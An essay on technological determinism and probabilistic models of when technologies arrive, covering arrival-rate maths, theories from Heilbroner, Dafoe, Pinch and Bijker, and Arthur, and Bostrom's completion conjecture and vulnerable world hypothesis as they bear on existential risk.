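# Technological Determinism, Probabilistic Models of Technological Change, and Existential Risk

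## What it means to call a technology inevitable

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a course that human choices barely alter. Many who hold it also believe that technology shapes the society that uses it. *Technological determinism*, an encyclopedia entry by Ungvarsky (2024), credits the economist and sociologist Thorstein Veblen with originating the term and divides determinists into hard and soft. Hard determinists see technology as an independent force to which society has to adjust. Soft determinists think technology plays a leading part, but that people's decisions can still change the outcome. A probabilistic account of technological change instead assigns probabilities to whether, when, in what order and in what form technologies appear. How far people can shift those probabilities is then an empirical question.

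### Two claims under one name

Much of the debate over determinism concerns technology's effect on society. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern form of determinism to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill brings a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with an industrial capitalist. The historian Lynn White later made a similar claim about the stirrup. A rider with stirrups could swing a sword or lunge with a spear without falling off. Armour, war horses and long training made armies of such riders expensive, and White argued that feudal society arose to support them. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman, in *Introductory essay* (1999), reply that the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest, and that among the Franks it worked together with other conditions, such as a decline in trade that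 left land as the only reliable source of wealth.

MacKenzie and Wajcman think determinism is partly right as a theory of society, because technology does alter how people live together. They reject it as a theory of technology, which assumes that technical change comes from outside society and then acts on it. The two claims are logically separate, but accepting the first gives people more reason to care about the second, because if technology greatly affects society and people can choose among technologies, those choices are among the most important a society makes. They argue that believing technology is autonomous takes these choices out of politics, since people ask how to adapt and stop asking what to build. They may well be right about this effect, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

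Ungvarsky reports a more common objection, that demand comes before invention. For example, people want a treatment for some condition, and then somebody develops the drug. This is an argument against the idea that technology has its own momentum. It is a weaker argument against inevitability, because a demand that nearly every society shares, such as for pain relief or military advantage, could produce the same inventions almost anywhere.

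People's ability to avoid a dangerous technology depends on whether technology follows its own course, which is the main subject from here on.

### Five questions

Calling a technology inevitable makes a claim about histories that did not happen. The technology writer Kevin Kelly accepts this in *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009), where he says that convincing proof would require rerunning history with disturbances and getting the same result each time. A person who says the result would be the same could mean at least five different things.

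1. Whether people ever gain the capability, meaning the thing they become able to do (getting light from electricity, say) as distinct from the particular device that lets them do it.
2. When they gain it.
3. In what order it comes, relative to other capabilities.
4. What form the device takes.
5. How people use it.

Kelly thinks the arrival of a technology is inevitable but its specific form is not. He holds that once the supporting technologies exist, somebody will take the next step, so the laser, the transistor and the steam turbine were all bound to appear in roughly the period and relative order that they did. The electric incandescent bulb was also inevitable, in his view, but a bulb with a coiled filament of carbonized bamboo was not, because such details depend on the inventor's personality, the available materials, the source of the money and luck.

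Kelly also accepts that how people use an invention is not inevitable. He describes a study by Spencer Weart of six research teams that each worked out, during the Second World War, the formula for whether a mass of nuclear fuel will sustain a chain reaction. The teams used different notation and assumptions. Four largely ignored the formula as mere theory, while two built it into their experiments, and one of those two went on to make a bomb. Kelly's second example is the transistor, which inventors in France and the United States arrived at independently. The French then put their research money into nuclear power and the Americans into telephones and semiconductors. Kelly concludes, in a large concession for a determinist, that the particulars often matter more to people than the part that was bound to happen.

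Whether a technology counts as inevitable also depends heavily on how loosely one describes it. A great many histories would produce "light from electricity", which covers arc lamps, filaments and diodes, but very few would produce "a bamboo filament in a vacuum bulb". A more abstract description makes a claim of inevitability more plausible, but the claim then covers less of what people care about. A weapon able to destroy a city may be close to inevitable under that description, but this leaves open questions of form, order and use, such as how many people can build one, how easily others can detect it, and whether a defence exists by the time it is built.

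A person can also think that a capability will certainly come but that its date could vary widely, and most arguments for delaying a technology rest on a position like this. The order in which technologies appear can be partly fixed by logic, since an electric railway requires electric motors, but still be open for two technologies that do not depend on each other. Someone can even be a determinist about use alone, regarding the invention of a weapon as an accident but holding that, once one state has it, its rivals must adopt it or lose. That reasoning belongs to military-economic adaptationism, Allan Dafoe's name for the view that military and economic competition selects which technologies and institutions survive.

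### Predicting and steering

In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, the technology researcher danah boyd (2024) describes determinism as reasoning of the form "if x, then y", in which a given action must lead to a given outcome. By this definition, the optimist who expects social media to connect the world and the critic who expects it to destroy democracy are making the same mistake. boyd rejects determinism but does not think every future is possible. In boyd's view, some futures are likelier than others, and a new technology, like a new law, makes some easier to reach and others harder. The size of this effect depends on the setting, so a bridge that joins two large cities for the first time changes far more than a bridge to nowhere.

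Most of the essay concerns what technologies do once they exist, but the same probabilistic reasoning applies to how they come to exist. A grant, a ban, a war or a chance laboratory result can each raise or lower the probability that a capability appears by a given date.

A determinist can still use probabilities. A person might put the chance of commercial fusion power by 2060 at 70 per cent and add that no policy will change that figure. The number would then reflect only that person's ignorance of a course already set. Determinists and their opponents disagree about whether the probability depends on what people do. A process is steerable if its probabilities change with people's choices, for example if the probability that a technology arrives depends on whether governments restrain the research. It is unsteerable if no choice open to anyone would change the probabilities. Steerability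 is a matter of degree and varies with who is choosing. A single laboratory may have almost no influence over the arrival of a technology that a few large states could postpone for decades.

It is easy to confuse being steerable with being unpredictable. All four combinations occur.

The sequencing of the human genome was fairly predictable and also steerable, in that more effort brought it forward. The publicly funded Human Genome Project had set a target date of 2005. As Doraszelski (2003) recounts in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, the company Celera Genomics challenged the project in 1998, and the project moved its target date to 2003 and sharply increased its pace. (Celera completed a draft first, in 2000.)

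Hard determinists think of technological change roughly as a solar eclipse, something people can predict but not control, though they can't predict its timing to the second as they can with an eclipse.

Chemotherapy, boyd's own example, is both unpredictable and steerable. No responsible doctor promises a given patient a cure, but the treatment makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely, and doctor and patient revise it as results come in.

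Nobody can predict when a single radioactive atom will decay or, in ordinary conditions, control when it does. Physicists know the chance of decay per year very precisely, but this knowledge does not let anyone influence it.

How well people have predicted technology is weak evidence about whether they can steer it. Predictions can fail even when people have no control over the outcome, as with the moment a radioactive atom decays, and they can succeed when people do have control, if forecasters correctly predict what people will choose to fund.

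### The arrival rate

The radioactive atom is also the simplest model for the arrival of an invention. Economists who study research races between firms use the hazard rate, which Doraszelski defines as the rate at which a discovery is made at a given time if nobody has made it before. For technology in general, this is the arrival rate, the chance per unit of time that a technology not yet invented will be invented.

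Let the rate be λ per year, and suppose for now that it stays constant. Divide a period of t years into n short intervals. The chance of arrival in each is about λt/n, so the chance that the technology fails to arrive in all of them is (1 − λt/n) multiplied by itself n times, which approaches exp(−λt) as the intervals get shorter. The probability that it has arrived by time t is therefore

P(t) = 1 − exp(−λt).

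If a technology has an illustrative arrival rate λ of 0.05 a year, the chance that it arrives within 20 years is 63 per cent, and the average wait is 1/λ, or 20 years. If restraint cuts the rate in half, to 0.025, the chance within 20 years drops to 39 per cent and the average wait doubles to 40 years. Within 200 years, however, both chances exceed 99 per cent. In the terms of the five questions, the timing of this technology is quite steerable, but whether it arrives at all is hardly steerable. In much of the literature's discussion of inevitability, determinists look at the equivalent of the 200-year figure and critics at the equivalent of the 20-year figure, and each side is right about the figure it considers.

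The near-certainty over 200 years comes from the assumption that the rate never changes. Suppose instead that it starts at 0.05 and falls smoothly, halving every ten years. What counts then is the total rate accumulated over time, which takes the place of λt in the formula. Here the total never exceeds 0.72, however long one waits, and the chance that the technology ever arrives is about 51 per cent. Nearly all of that chance falls in the first fifty years. (If the rate instead held steady for each decade and then dropped by half at a stroke, the figure would be 63 per cent.)

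A falling rate does not always have this effect. Suppose the rate again starts at 0.05, but falls to half its starting value after ten years, a third after twenty, a quarter after thirty, and so on. This decline is slower in its later stages, and the accumulated total grows without limit. The technology is therefore certain to arrive eventually, though the wait may be very long.

| Arrival rate per year | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 200 years | Chance of ever arriving |
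|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.05 | 63% | over 99% | 100% |
| Constant at 0.025 | 39% | over 99% | 100% |
| Starts at 0.05, halves every ten years | 42% | 51% | 51% |
| Starts at 0.05, falls to a half, a third, a quarter after 10, 20, 30 years | 42% | 78% | 100% |

The technology is therefore certain to arrive eventually only if the rate does not fall too quickly. In both declining cases, the probability that it arrives within twenty years is about 42 per cent, but in one case it is certain to arrive eventually, while in the other the probability is close to 50 per cent. An observer could not tell from two decades of experience with a research ban which case applied.

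Doraszelski's model partly explains why a rate might fall in one way and not the other. A firm's rate of discovery is the sum of two parts, one that depends on its current research effort and one that depends on the knowledge it has built up from past effort. That knowledge can depreciate as staff leave and organizations forget. If research stops altogether, the first part goes to zero. If the remaining knowledge then depreciates by about 7 per cent a year, and the rate is proportional to it, the rate halves every ten years, as in the table's third row. If knowledge does not depreciate, the rate stays at whatever level the old knowledge supports, and the discovery still comes eventually. On this reasoning, the lasting success of a halt depends on losing knowledge as well as on stopping research. Doraszelski built the equation for two firms racing for a patent, and a whole field of science,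 with libraries and published papers, presumably loses knowledge more slowly than a firm.

A constant rate is also unrealistic because it implies that fifty years of failed work bring the technology no closer. Doraszelski criticizes earlier models of research races for making past effort irrelevant in this way. Real rates also depend on prerequisites. Nobody in 1700 could have made a transistor, and the rate for it could rise above zero only after a long series of other discoveries. The formula is best used to check what a claim of inevitability assumes, but it is a poor guide to when a technology will be invented.

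Nobody observes λ directly, either. Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* describes one way to deal with this, in a forecasting model for artificial general intelligence (roughly, software that can match people across most intellectual work). The model treats each calendar year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. It estimates next year's chance with a version of Laplace's rule of succession, which lowers the estimate with each failure. The estimate falls because the forecaster has learned from the failures, while the model holds the rate itself fixed.

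### Why the dispute matters to existential risk

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) counts a risk as existential if it could cause the premature extinction of the intelligent life that began on Earth, or could drastically and permanently damage that life's prospects of a good future. The philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the word "premature" is needed because the heat death of the universe makes eventual extinction certain.

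Bostrom argues that natural risks such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes pose little existential risk over the next century, since humanity has already survived them for hundreds of thousands of years. Humanity has no such record with the dangers it creates. He thinks most of the biggest existential risks are linked to future technological breakthroughs, and names advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence. He reports that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for total existential risk this century are fairly typical among people who have examined the matter, though they rely heavily on subjective judgment.

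If dangerous technologies will arrive whatever anyone does, people can only prepare for them, and the case for drastic preparation becomes strong. Under Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, for example, continued technological development will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. If choices can shift the probabilities, people may also be able to avoid a dangerous technology, delay it, or develop a safeguard first.

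Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes both extinction and permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes near the capabilities it could have had. One of his examples of stagnation is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change, so halting all technology would not be safe by his definition. Restraint therefore has to be selective, which is possible only if people can alter the prospects of one technology without blocking others.

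## Theories of why technology takes the course it does

### A fixed sequence

Whether people can hold back one technology without blocking the others depends partly on what sets the course of technology. The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, argued that technology advances along a single path, on which no society can reach the steam-mill before passing through the hand-mill, or nuclear power before mastering electricity. He limited the claim to technologies of production and to societies that want to develop them.

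Heilbroner gave three grounds for this view. Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests they are all working along one frontier of knowledge. Technology also seems to advance without leaps. For example, nobody in 1700 was trying to get power from the atom. Finally, he thought many scientists could predict in general terms what people would be able to do 25 or even 50 years later.

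Heilbroner admitted that this was no proof, and other accounts of technology fit the same facts. Technology could advance without leaps and still follow a path that nobody can predict. Good forecasts also don't show that people were unable to change the outcome. On simultaneous invention, Heilbroner cites the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying and at least eight methods of geophysical prospecting. Gilfillan asked why such inventions would arrive in groups if nothing caused them. His list does suggest that a capability comes when conditions are ripe for it. But it also shows that the same capability can take many forms, so it is weak evidence for a single path.

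Heilbroner's better argument is that people cannot build much beyond what they know, and that they also need the skill to make the parts. Hero of Alexandria had a steam engine in antiquity, but only as an expensive toy. A useful engine needs large, fairly accurate iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder. Other industries must also be able to adapt their products to a new machine. That requires specialised firms, which need capital, and capital builds up slowly.

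Allan Dafoe gave a more recent example in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Researchers knew how to train neural networks by gradient descent (adjusting a network little by little to reduce its errors) long before the method had much effect, because computing cost too much. Dafoe argued that even if nobody had thought of the method earlier, somebody would very probably have found it once computing became cheap enough for any doctoral student to experiment. On this reasoning, the falling price of computing determined roughly when the breakthrough would come.

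These constraints still leave open the order of technologies that do not depend on each other. Suppose there are two independent lines of five inventions, and each invention depends on the one before it in its line. The ten inventions can then appear in 252 different orders. If one line ends in a weapon and the other in the defence against it, either can come first. Heilbroner could reply that lines of invention are rarely so separate, because industries have to advance together. Links between the lines would rule out some of the 252 orders, but how many depends on the particular technologies.

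Critics also point to technologies that never fully developed. A blog post on theories of history, *technological inevitability* (2008), gives the ancient water mill and the Betamax video recorder as examples. Neither is strong evidence against Heilbroner. Water mills did spread later, and archaeologists have found more Roman ones than historians once expected. Betamax lost to VHS, but VHS also let people record television at home, so the capability survived the failure of one device.

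Heilbroner's own concessions weaken his argument more. He notes that some societies invent very little, and that the rewards a society offers affect where its technology advances. Engineers introduced interchangeable parts in France and then, independently, in England, but the system did not catch on in either country for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. He also thought that technology seemed autonomous mainly under the market economies of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when improvements spread without anyone deciding that they should and governments had few means of controlling them. He expected determinism to remain a problem until the public gained far more control over technology, which implies that he thought such control was possible.

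### Bimber's three meanings

The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in a chapter of the collection that Smith edited, distinguishes three things that people call technological determinism.

- **Normative:** people come to value efficiency and productivity above their other standards, so that technology seems to run by itself.
- **Unintended consequences:** technology has effects that nobody foresaw or controls.
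- **Nomological** (from the Greek for "law"): given the laws of nature and the present state of technology, society can develop in only one way.

Bimber takes the term "technological determinism" literally. An account must hold that earlier conditions and laws fix what follows, whatever people want, and it must give technology itself an essential part in this. The normative account fails because the norms belong to people, who could in principle give them up. The unintended consequences account fails because a surprising effect need not be a necessary one. Only the nomological account meets both conditions. Using Karl Marx as his test case, Bimber argues that a theory of history that met them would be implausible. He would therefore drop the language of determinism from the debate.

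Bimber's definition is clear, but it makes determinism too easy to refute for judging risk. If the greatest possible effort could delay a dangerous technology by only a week, Bimber would not call its arrival determined, even though people would have almost no control over it. His argument does not refute the view that choices *barely* alter the course of technology. Heilbroner's essay is often used as an example of the nomological account, but it is milder than that label implies. On technology's effects on society, Heilbroner recommended what the philosopher William James called soft determinism.

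### Competition between groups

Heilbroner says little about why a society would continue along the path when many of its members would rather stop. Dafoe offers a reason in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He had begun a doctorate at Cornell University in a department known for close historical studies of technology, where, he told 80,000 Hours, people dismissed determinism as a straw man that no serious scholar held. He thought it was a family of claims, some of them plausible.

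The easiest theory to accept is that people can build political aims into things, as when planners gave Paris long, straight boulevards that helped cavalry reach riots. Another is technological momentum, in which money already spent and habits already formed make a system hard to change. A city that has spread out around the car, for instance, cannot easily become a dense city for pedestrians. Dafoe also includes the political theorist Langdon Winner's view that societies drift on a sea of unintended consequences. In that case, neither a hidden structure nor human choice sets technology's course, so people could neither predict nor steer it. The most ambitious claims concern patterns over centuries, such as growth in the speed of transport and in the energy a civilisation can use.

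Dafoe explains these long patterns with military-economic adaptationism. When a new technology appears, every group is at first free to ignore it. Then one group uses it in a way that brings more wealth or military power, and its rivals must adopt it too or lose resources to that group. After many rounds of this, the ways of living that survive are those that compete well.

Most of this competitive pressure acts without a war. Leaders foresee what would happen if they fell behind, so they adopt the technology in advance, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing one aeroplane after another. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection. The result need not be good for anyone, and he notes that the typical person's health and welfare probably declined between the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution.

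Selection is strong when rivals are close and hostile, the technology gives a large advantage, and that advantage has plenty of time to affect the outcome. Distance, peace or a small difference in performance weakens selection by protecting groups that don't adopt the technology. Dafoe's main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who restricted firearms and most foreign contact for over 200 years. He overstates the case when he says that the Japanese lost the technology, since farmers kept matchlock guns to scare animals from their crops. The shoguns were able to choose these restrictions, but only while stronger states left Japan alone. The sea protected the country until 1853, when the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and within decades Japan had industrialised.

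Dafoe's British example, from the historian Thomas Hughes, involves much weaker pressure. Britain long kept small local power stations, which suited its tradition of local government. It moved to a national grid when keeping them became too expensive in wartime. Dafoe dates this change to the Second World War, but Parliament had already created the body that built the grid in 1926, so the First World War fits better.

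The scale at which scholars work also affects what they find. Dafoe observes that those who study inventions close up tend to conclude that individuals and ideas decide the outcome, while those who study centuries tend towards determinism. He compares the first group to scientists who know that wind and thrown stones make waves and dismiss a colleague's claim that the Moon moves the sea. The colleague is right about the tides, even without knowing how the Moon causes them. The comparison shows that both groups could be right at their own scale, but it doesn't show that the long patterns in history have a single cause, as the tides do.

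One objection is that the theory risks being circular. If the only sign that a technology was competitive is that it survived, then saying that competitive technologies survive explains nothing. Biologists have had the same argument about adaptation. Dafoe can reply that people can often measure an advantage beforehand, and that the Japanese could see Perry's ships moving against the wind without sails. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, also objected that a country such as Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, hardly chooses its technologies for fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a great deal, but said that warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence domestic politics.

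A more important limit is that Dafoe's account begins once the technology exists. Competition is a much better explanation of why groups adopt an invention than of why anyone made it. It can still affect invention indirectly, because a government that expects to need a weapon will pay for the research and so raise the arrival rate. The pressure also requires rivals who might build the technology. If every state able to build it agreed not to, and could check that the others complied, none of them would fall behind.

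### Social construction

Social constructivism, the school that Dafoe met at Cornell, starts from the inventors and users. *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* states its general claim that social choices influence innovation at every point, so a finished technology reflects the people who argued over it. This is now the usual view among specialists. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) complains that it is not the usual view outside universities, where politicians and engineers still speak of technology as an external force acting on people.

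The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made the bicycle the standard example in a 1984 article. The most familiar bicycle of the 1870s had a very large front wheel, with the rider sitting above it. Pinch and Bijker ask what each group of people at the time wanted from a bicycle, rather than treating the high wheel as a clumsy step towards the modern design, as people tend to in hindsight. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and took nerve to ride. Women, whose clothing made it almost unusable, and older men, who feared a fall over the handlebars, considered it unsafe. The groups disagreed about what the bicycle was for, and therefore about whether it worked, which Pinch and Bijker call interpretive flexibility.

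Designers tried many ways to address these complaints. The low "safety" bicycle, with two similar wheels and a chain driving the rear one, took about nineteen years, from 1879 to 1898, to become the standard. The air-filled tyre helped to settle the matter. John Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration, but racing cyclists did not regard vibration as a problem and laughed at the tyre. When riders with air tyres started winning races, the racers came to see the tyre as a way to go faster, and this change in its meaning ended the dispute. Pinch and Bijker call the end of such a dispute closure.

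*Critical Constructivism* credits this approach with freeing the study of technology from determinism. The history of the bicycle supports a much smaller claim. Air tyres were faster on the roads and tracks of the time, whatever any group thought of them. The basic layout of the safety bicycle has also changed little since, even though riders' tastes and purposes differ widely, which suggests that it had real technical advantages. A constructivist would answer that speed could settle the dispute only because racing cyclists had influence, and that a group which cared more about cost or punctures might have chosen differently. That is possible, but records of a dispute over a design cover only the outcome that occurred, so they cannot show what would have happened if the other side had won.

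The groups fought over the bicycle's form, but every design let people travel quickly under their own power. This matters for the question of inevitability because nothing in the history suggests that a different mix of groups would have kept bicycles from being developed.

Yet the line between form and capability again depends on how the capability is described. Fast travel on two wheels was possible before the dispute over the bicycle's form ended, but it became available to almost anybody only with the safety bicycle, the form that won. The safety bicycle let women and older people who could not ride the high wheel travel independently.

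### Increasing returns and early luck

Pinch and Bijker describe one history, whereas the economist W. Brian Arthur built a model in which chance decides between technologies and showed when the effects of chance last. In the best-known version, published in 1989, two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B. The key assumption is increasing returns, meaning that each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for example because engineers learn from experience or suppliers start making compatible parts.

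For example, suppose *a* people have already adopted A and *b* people have adopted B. Users who prefer A value it at 5 + *a* and value B at *b*, while those who prefer B value it at 5 + *b* and value A at *a*. At first everyone picks their favourite, so each new arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead, *a* − *b*, by one. Once A leads by six, even the people who prefer B find A more valuable, and from then on everyone chooses A. The same happens for B if it gets six ahead. One of them always wins eventually, after 36 arrivals on average, and each is equally likely to win. Without increasing returns, users would go on choosing their favourites and the market would stay roughly evenly split.

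Arthur calls this outcome lock-in. In this model, technology is easy to steer early on but very hard to steer later. Paying the first two users to take A raises its chance of winning from 50 to 67 per cent. When A has just reached its lead of six, a person who prefers B would go back to choosing B if offered slightly more than one unit of value. After another hundred people have taken A, the offer would have to exceed 101 units. The worse technology can also win if it happens to take the lead before the other has had a chance to improve.

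A simpler model of the same kind is a Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely on the next draw. After two draws, the chance of two reds is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance of two blues is the same, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After 100 draws, every number of reds from 0 to 100 is also equally likely. Any particular order of draws that contains *k* reds has probability *k*!(100 − *k*)!/101!, and there are 100!/(*k*!(100 − *k*)!) such orders, so the probability of drawing *k* reds is 1/101 for every *k*.

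| After 100 draws or tosses | Pólya urn | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 reds or heads | 1% | 8% |
| Between 40 and 60 | 21% | 96% |
| At most 10, or at least 90 | 22% | practically 0% |

Every number of reds from 0 to 100 is therefore equally likely, whereas a hundred coin tosses nearly always give a number of heads close to 50. In any single run of the urn, however, the proportion of red balls eventually settles and hardly moves. No law requires the particular share it reaches, and another run would probably settle at a different one, but an observer who arrived late and saw a steady 73 per cent red might well look for such a law.

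The urn also shows why early choices matter more than later ones. Making the first draw red would raise the chance of a long-run red majority from 50 to 75 per cent. If the first hundred draws split evenly, making the next one red would raise it only from 50 to about 54 per cent.

The urn model leaves out quality, since red balls are no better than blue ones. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the claims in much of the literature on path dependence are probably overstated, because some technologies were more viable than their rivals and would have won anyway. Electric cars are a common example of a path not taken. Wiblin suggested that early investment could have brought practical electric cars forward by five or ten years, but not to the 1920s. To answer Dafoe's objection, Arthur would have to argue that competing technologies are sometimes close enough in quality for luck to decide between them,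 and historical evidence would be needed to show how often this happens.

### Keyboards and reactors

The economic historian Paul David offered the most famous case in 1985. The QWERTY layout dates from the 1870s, when Christopher Latham Sholes was trying to stop the metal arms of his typewriter from jamming. Typists learned the layout, employers bought machines to suit them, and new typists learned the layout employers already had. By the time machines no longer jammed that way, nobody had much reason to switch alone. Hardly anyone adopted the layout August Dvorak patented in the 1930s, although he claimed it was much faster and David cited US Navy experiments in which the extra speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

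The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked the story in 1990. They found serious flaws in the Navy's experiments and evidence that Dvorak had been involved in them. A more careful trial for the US government in 1956 found that retraining typists on Dvorak's layout was not worth the cost. Early QWERTY machines had also competed with many other keyboards. More generally, Liebowitz and Margolis argued that if a locked-in technology is much worse than another, somebody can make money by organising the change, so large mistakes should not last.

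David answered in later work that path dependence means history selects the outcome, which need not be bad. That is a fair defence of the concept, but in making it he gives up the claim that made the example striking, that an inferior layout had won. QWERTY now looks like the result of an accident that settled the choice between layouts of roughly similar merit.

The economist Robin Cowan (1990) studied why most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Britain and France had developed reactors that used graphite and gas, and Canada had developed one that used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. The US Navy had chosen light water in the early 1950s because it suited submarines. When the American government then wanted a civilian power station quickly, partly for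 Cold War prestige, the naval design was ready. Experience and subsidies improved it further, and manufacturers sold early plants at fixed prices below cost. In 1969, France abandoned its own design and adopted light water.

Cowan argued that light water may not have been the best choice for producing electricity. His critics can fairly say that nobody knows whether another design would have been better, because the others never received the same investment, and that Canada's success with heavy water shows that lock-in was incomplete. But even if light water was not worse, a small group of naval officers and engineers who were thinking about submarines strongly influenced what kind of power station much of the world would build.

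Nuclear electricity, like the bicycle, would have arrived with any of the designs, but the choice among them affected the danger of weapons proliferation. Graphite and heavy-water reactors can run on natural uranium, and many can change fuel while operating, which makes it easier to produce plutonium for weapons. Light-water reactors usually need enriched uranium, and operators must shut them down to refuel, which inspectors can notice. These differences barely affect the price of electricity. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument therefore gives little reason to expect the market to correct a dangerous choice of reactor, since buyers have a reason to correct mistakes that cost them money but much less reason to correct mistakes that harm other people.

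### Which questions the theories answer

The theories conflict less than their authors suggest, because they mostly address different questions: whether technologies are developed, when, in what order, in what form, and for what use.

| Theory | What it helps to explain | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbroner's fixed sequence | Order, where one technology requires another; the earliest possible date | Order between unrelated technologies, form, use |
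| Dafoe's military-economic adaptationism | Use, especially adoption under pressure; timing, through funding | Who first invents something, and which of several equally effective forms spreads |
| Pinch and Bijker's social construction | Form, and who can use the result | Whether the capability would have come anyway |
| Arthur's increasing returns | Which of several competing forms becomes standard | Whether any of them would have been invented |

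None of these theories establishes whether a given capability must ever arrive. People can use Heilbroner's prerequisites to identify when a technology is impossible, but not to predict how soon it will appear once it becomes possible. The other theories mostly assume that invention happens.

Dafoe and Arthur disagree directly when groups compete using different forms of the same technology. The outcome then depends mostly on how much more effective one form is than the other. If one is much more effective, strong competition should eventually overcome an early lead, as Perry's steamships overcame Japan's isolation. If the forms are about equally effective for the people who use them, an early choice can last for decades, even when one is far more dangerous to everybody else.

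## Existential risk arguments that assume dangerous technology will arrive

### The completion conjecture

Theories of prerequisites, competition and luck leave open whether a given capability must ever arrive. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which states that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will sooner or later gain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A technology is possible in this sense if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

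Someone could believe the conjecture and still think that the date, order, form and use of every technology are open. It concerns capabilities rather than the devices that provide them, and it gives no dates or order. Bostrom adds that people may obtain a capability and never use it. He also accepts that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or inventions might arrive in a slow trickle instead. The conjecture applies only while research continues, so it doesn't cover a world in which civilization collapses or a government stops all research.

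Funding one line of research over another brings some capabilities forward, but Bostrom expects completion because he thinks the neglected ones still come. In his view, people reach them either by an indirect route or because general progress in instruments and understanding makes the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

This means that the chance per year of developing a neglected technology never falls to zero. Suppose that a ban makes the rate halve every ten years from 0.05, as in the earlier example with a 51 per cent chance of ever arriving. Now add a constant 0.001 a year for stray efforts that the ban fails to catch. Over the first fifty years, the chance of arrival rises only from 50 to 53 per cent. Over 1,000 years it is 82 per cent, over 5,000 years it is 99.7 per cent, and eventually the technology is certain to arrive. If Bostrom is right about tiny efforts,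 completion follows, but it could take longer than recorded history.

He names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though other research continues. A permanent, selective ban would be an example, so anyone who uses the conjecture to show that such bans must fail is assuming what they want to prove. The argument from tiny efforts supports that assumption only if enforcement does not keep pace, and progress that makes a forbidden technology easier to build could also make it easier to detect.

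In a shorter essay of the same title, Bostrom himself describes a world in which a ban might last. A singleton, his word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, would have no outside competitor and so would escape the pressure that Dafoe describes. He also asks people who doubt that some technology will ever come whether they mean that it is impossible or only that it will take a long time, and whether they would still say "never" if given two hundred years, or ten thousand. This is a fair question, since many people who say "never" probably mean "not soon". But a delay of two hundred years would matter a great deal to everyone who lived during it.

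The phrase "important basic capabilities" is vague, and Bostrom doesn't define it. People who repeat the conjecture sometimes leave it out. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, for example, extends the claim to all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow. That version is almost certainly false, because physics allows far more technologies than anyone will ever build. Bostrom's qualifier avoids this problem, but readers then have to decide whether a cheap way to kill millions of people is an important basic capability or only a special use of several others. An existential risk argument built on the conjecture depends on the answer.

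### The urn and the black ball

Ten years later, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asked what would happen if one of the capabilities yet to be developed were ruinous. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that people have never drawn one to luck rather than careful policy. People also cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

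His main illustration begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who read in a newspaper in September 1933 that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anybody could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, a scenario he calls "easy nukes".

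Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would spread the secret further. If he persuaded the American government to ban nuclear physics, it would have to close university departments without giving a reason. Some of the dismissed physicists would guess the reason, and one would eventually talk. Scientists in other countries would make the same discovery independently. Governments could try to confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some, and broken glass would remain on the ground for decades. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed, and the survivors live under constant surveillance, with execution on the spot for owning forbidden materials. In his pessimistic version, society breaks down until nobody can assemble a bomb, and the danger returns when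 people relearn how to make glass and electricity.

The secret gets out in this story because so many people could reveal it. If 100 physicists know it and each independently has a 3 per cent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Bostrom calls a related problem the unilateralist's curse. When many people share a goal but judge the evidence differently, a very unwise action becomes likely if any one of them can take it alone.

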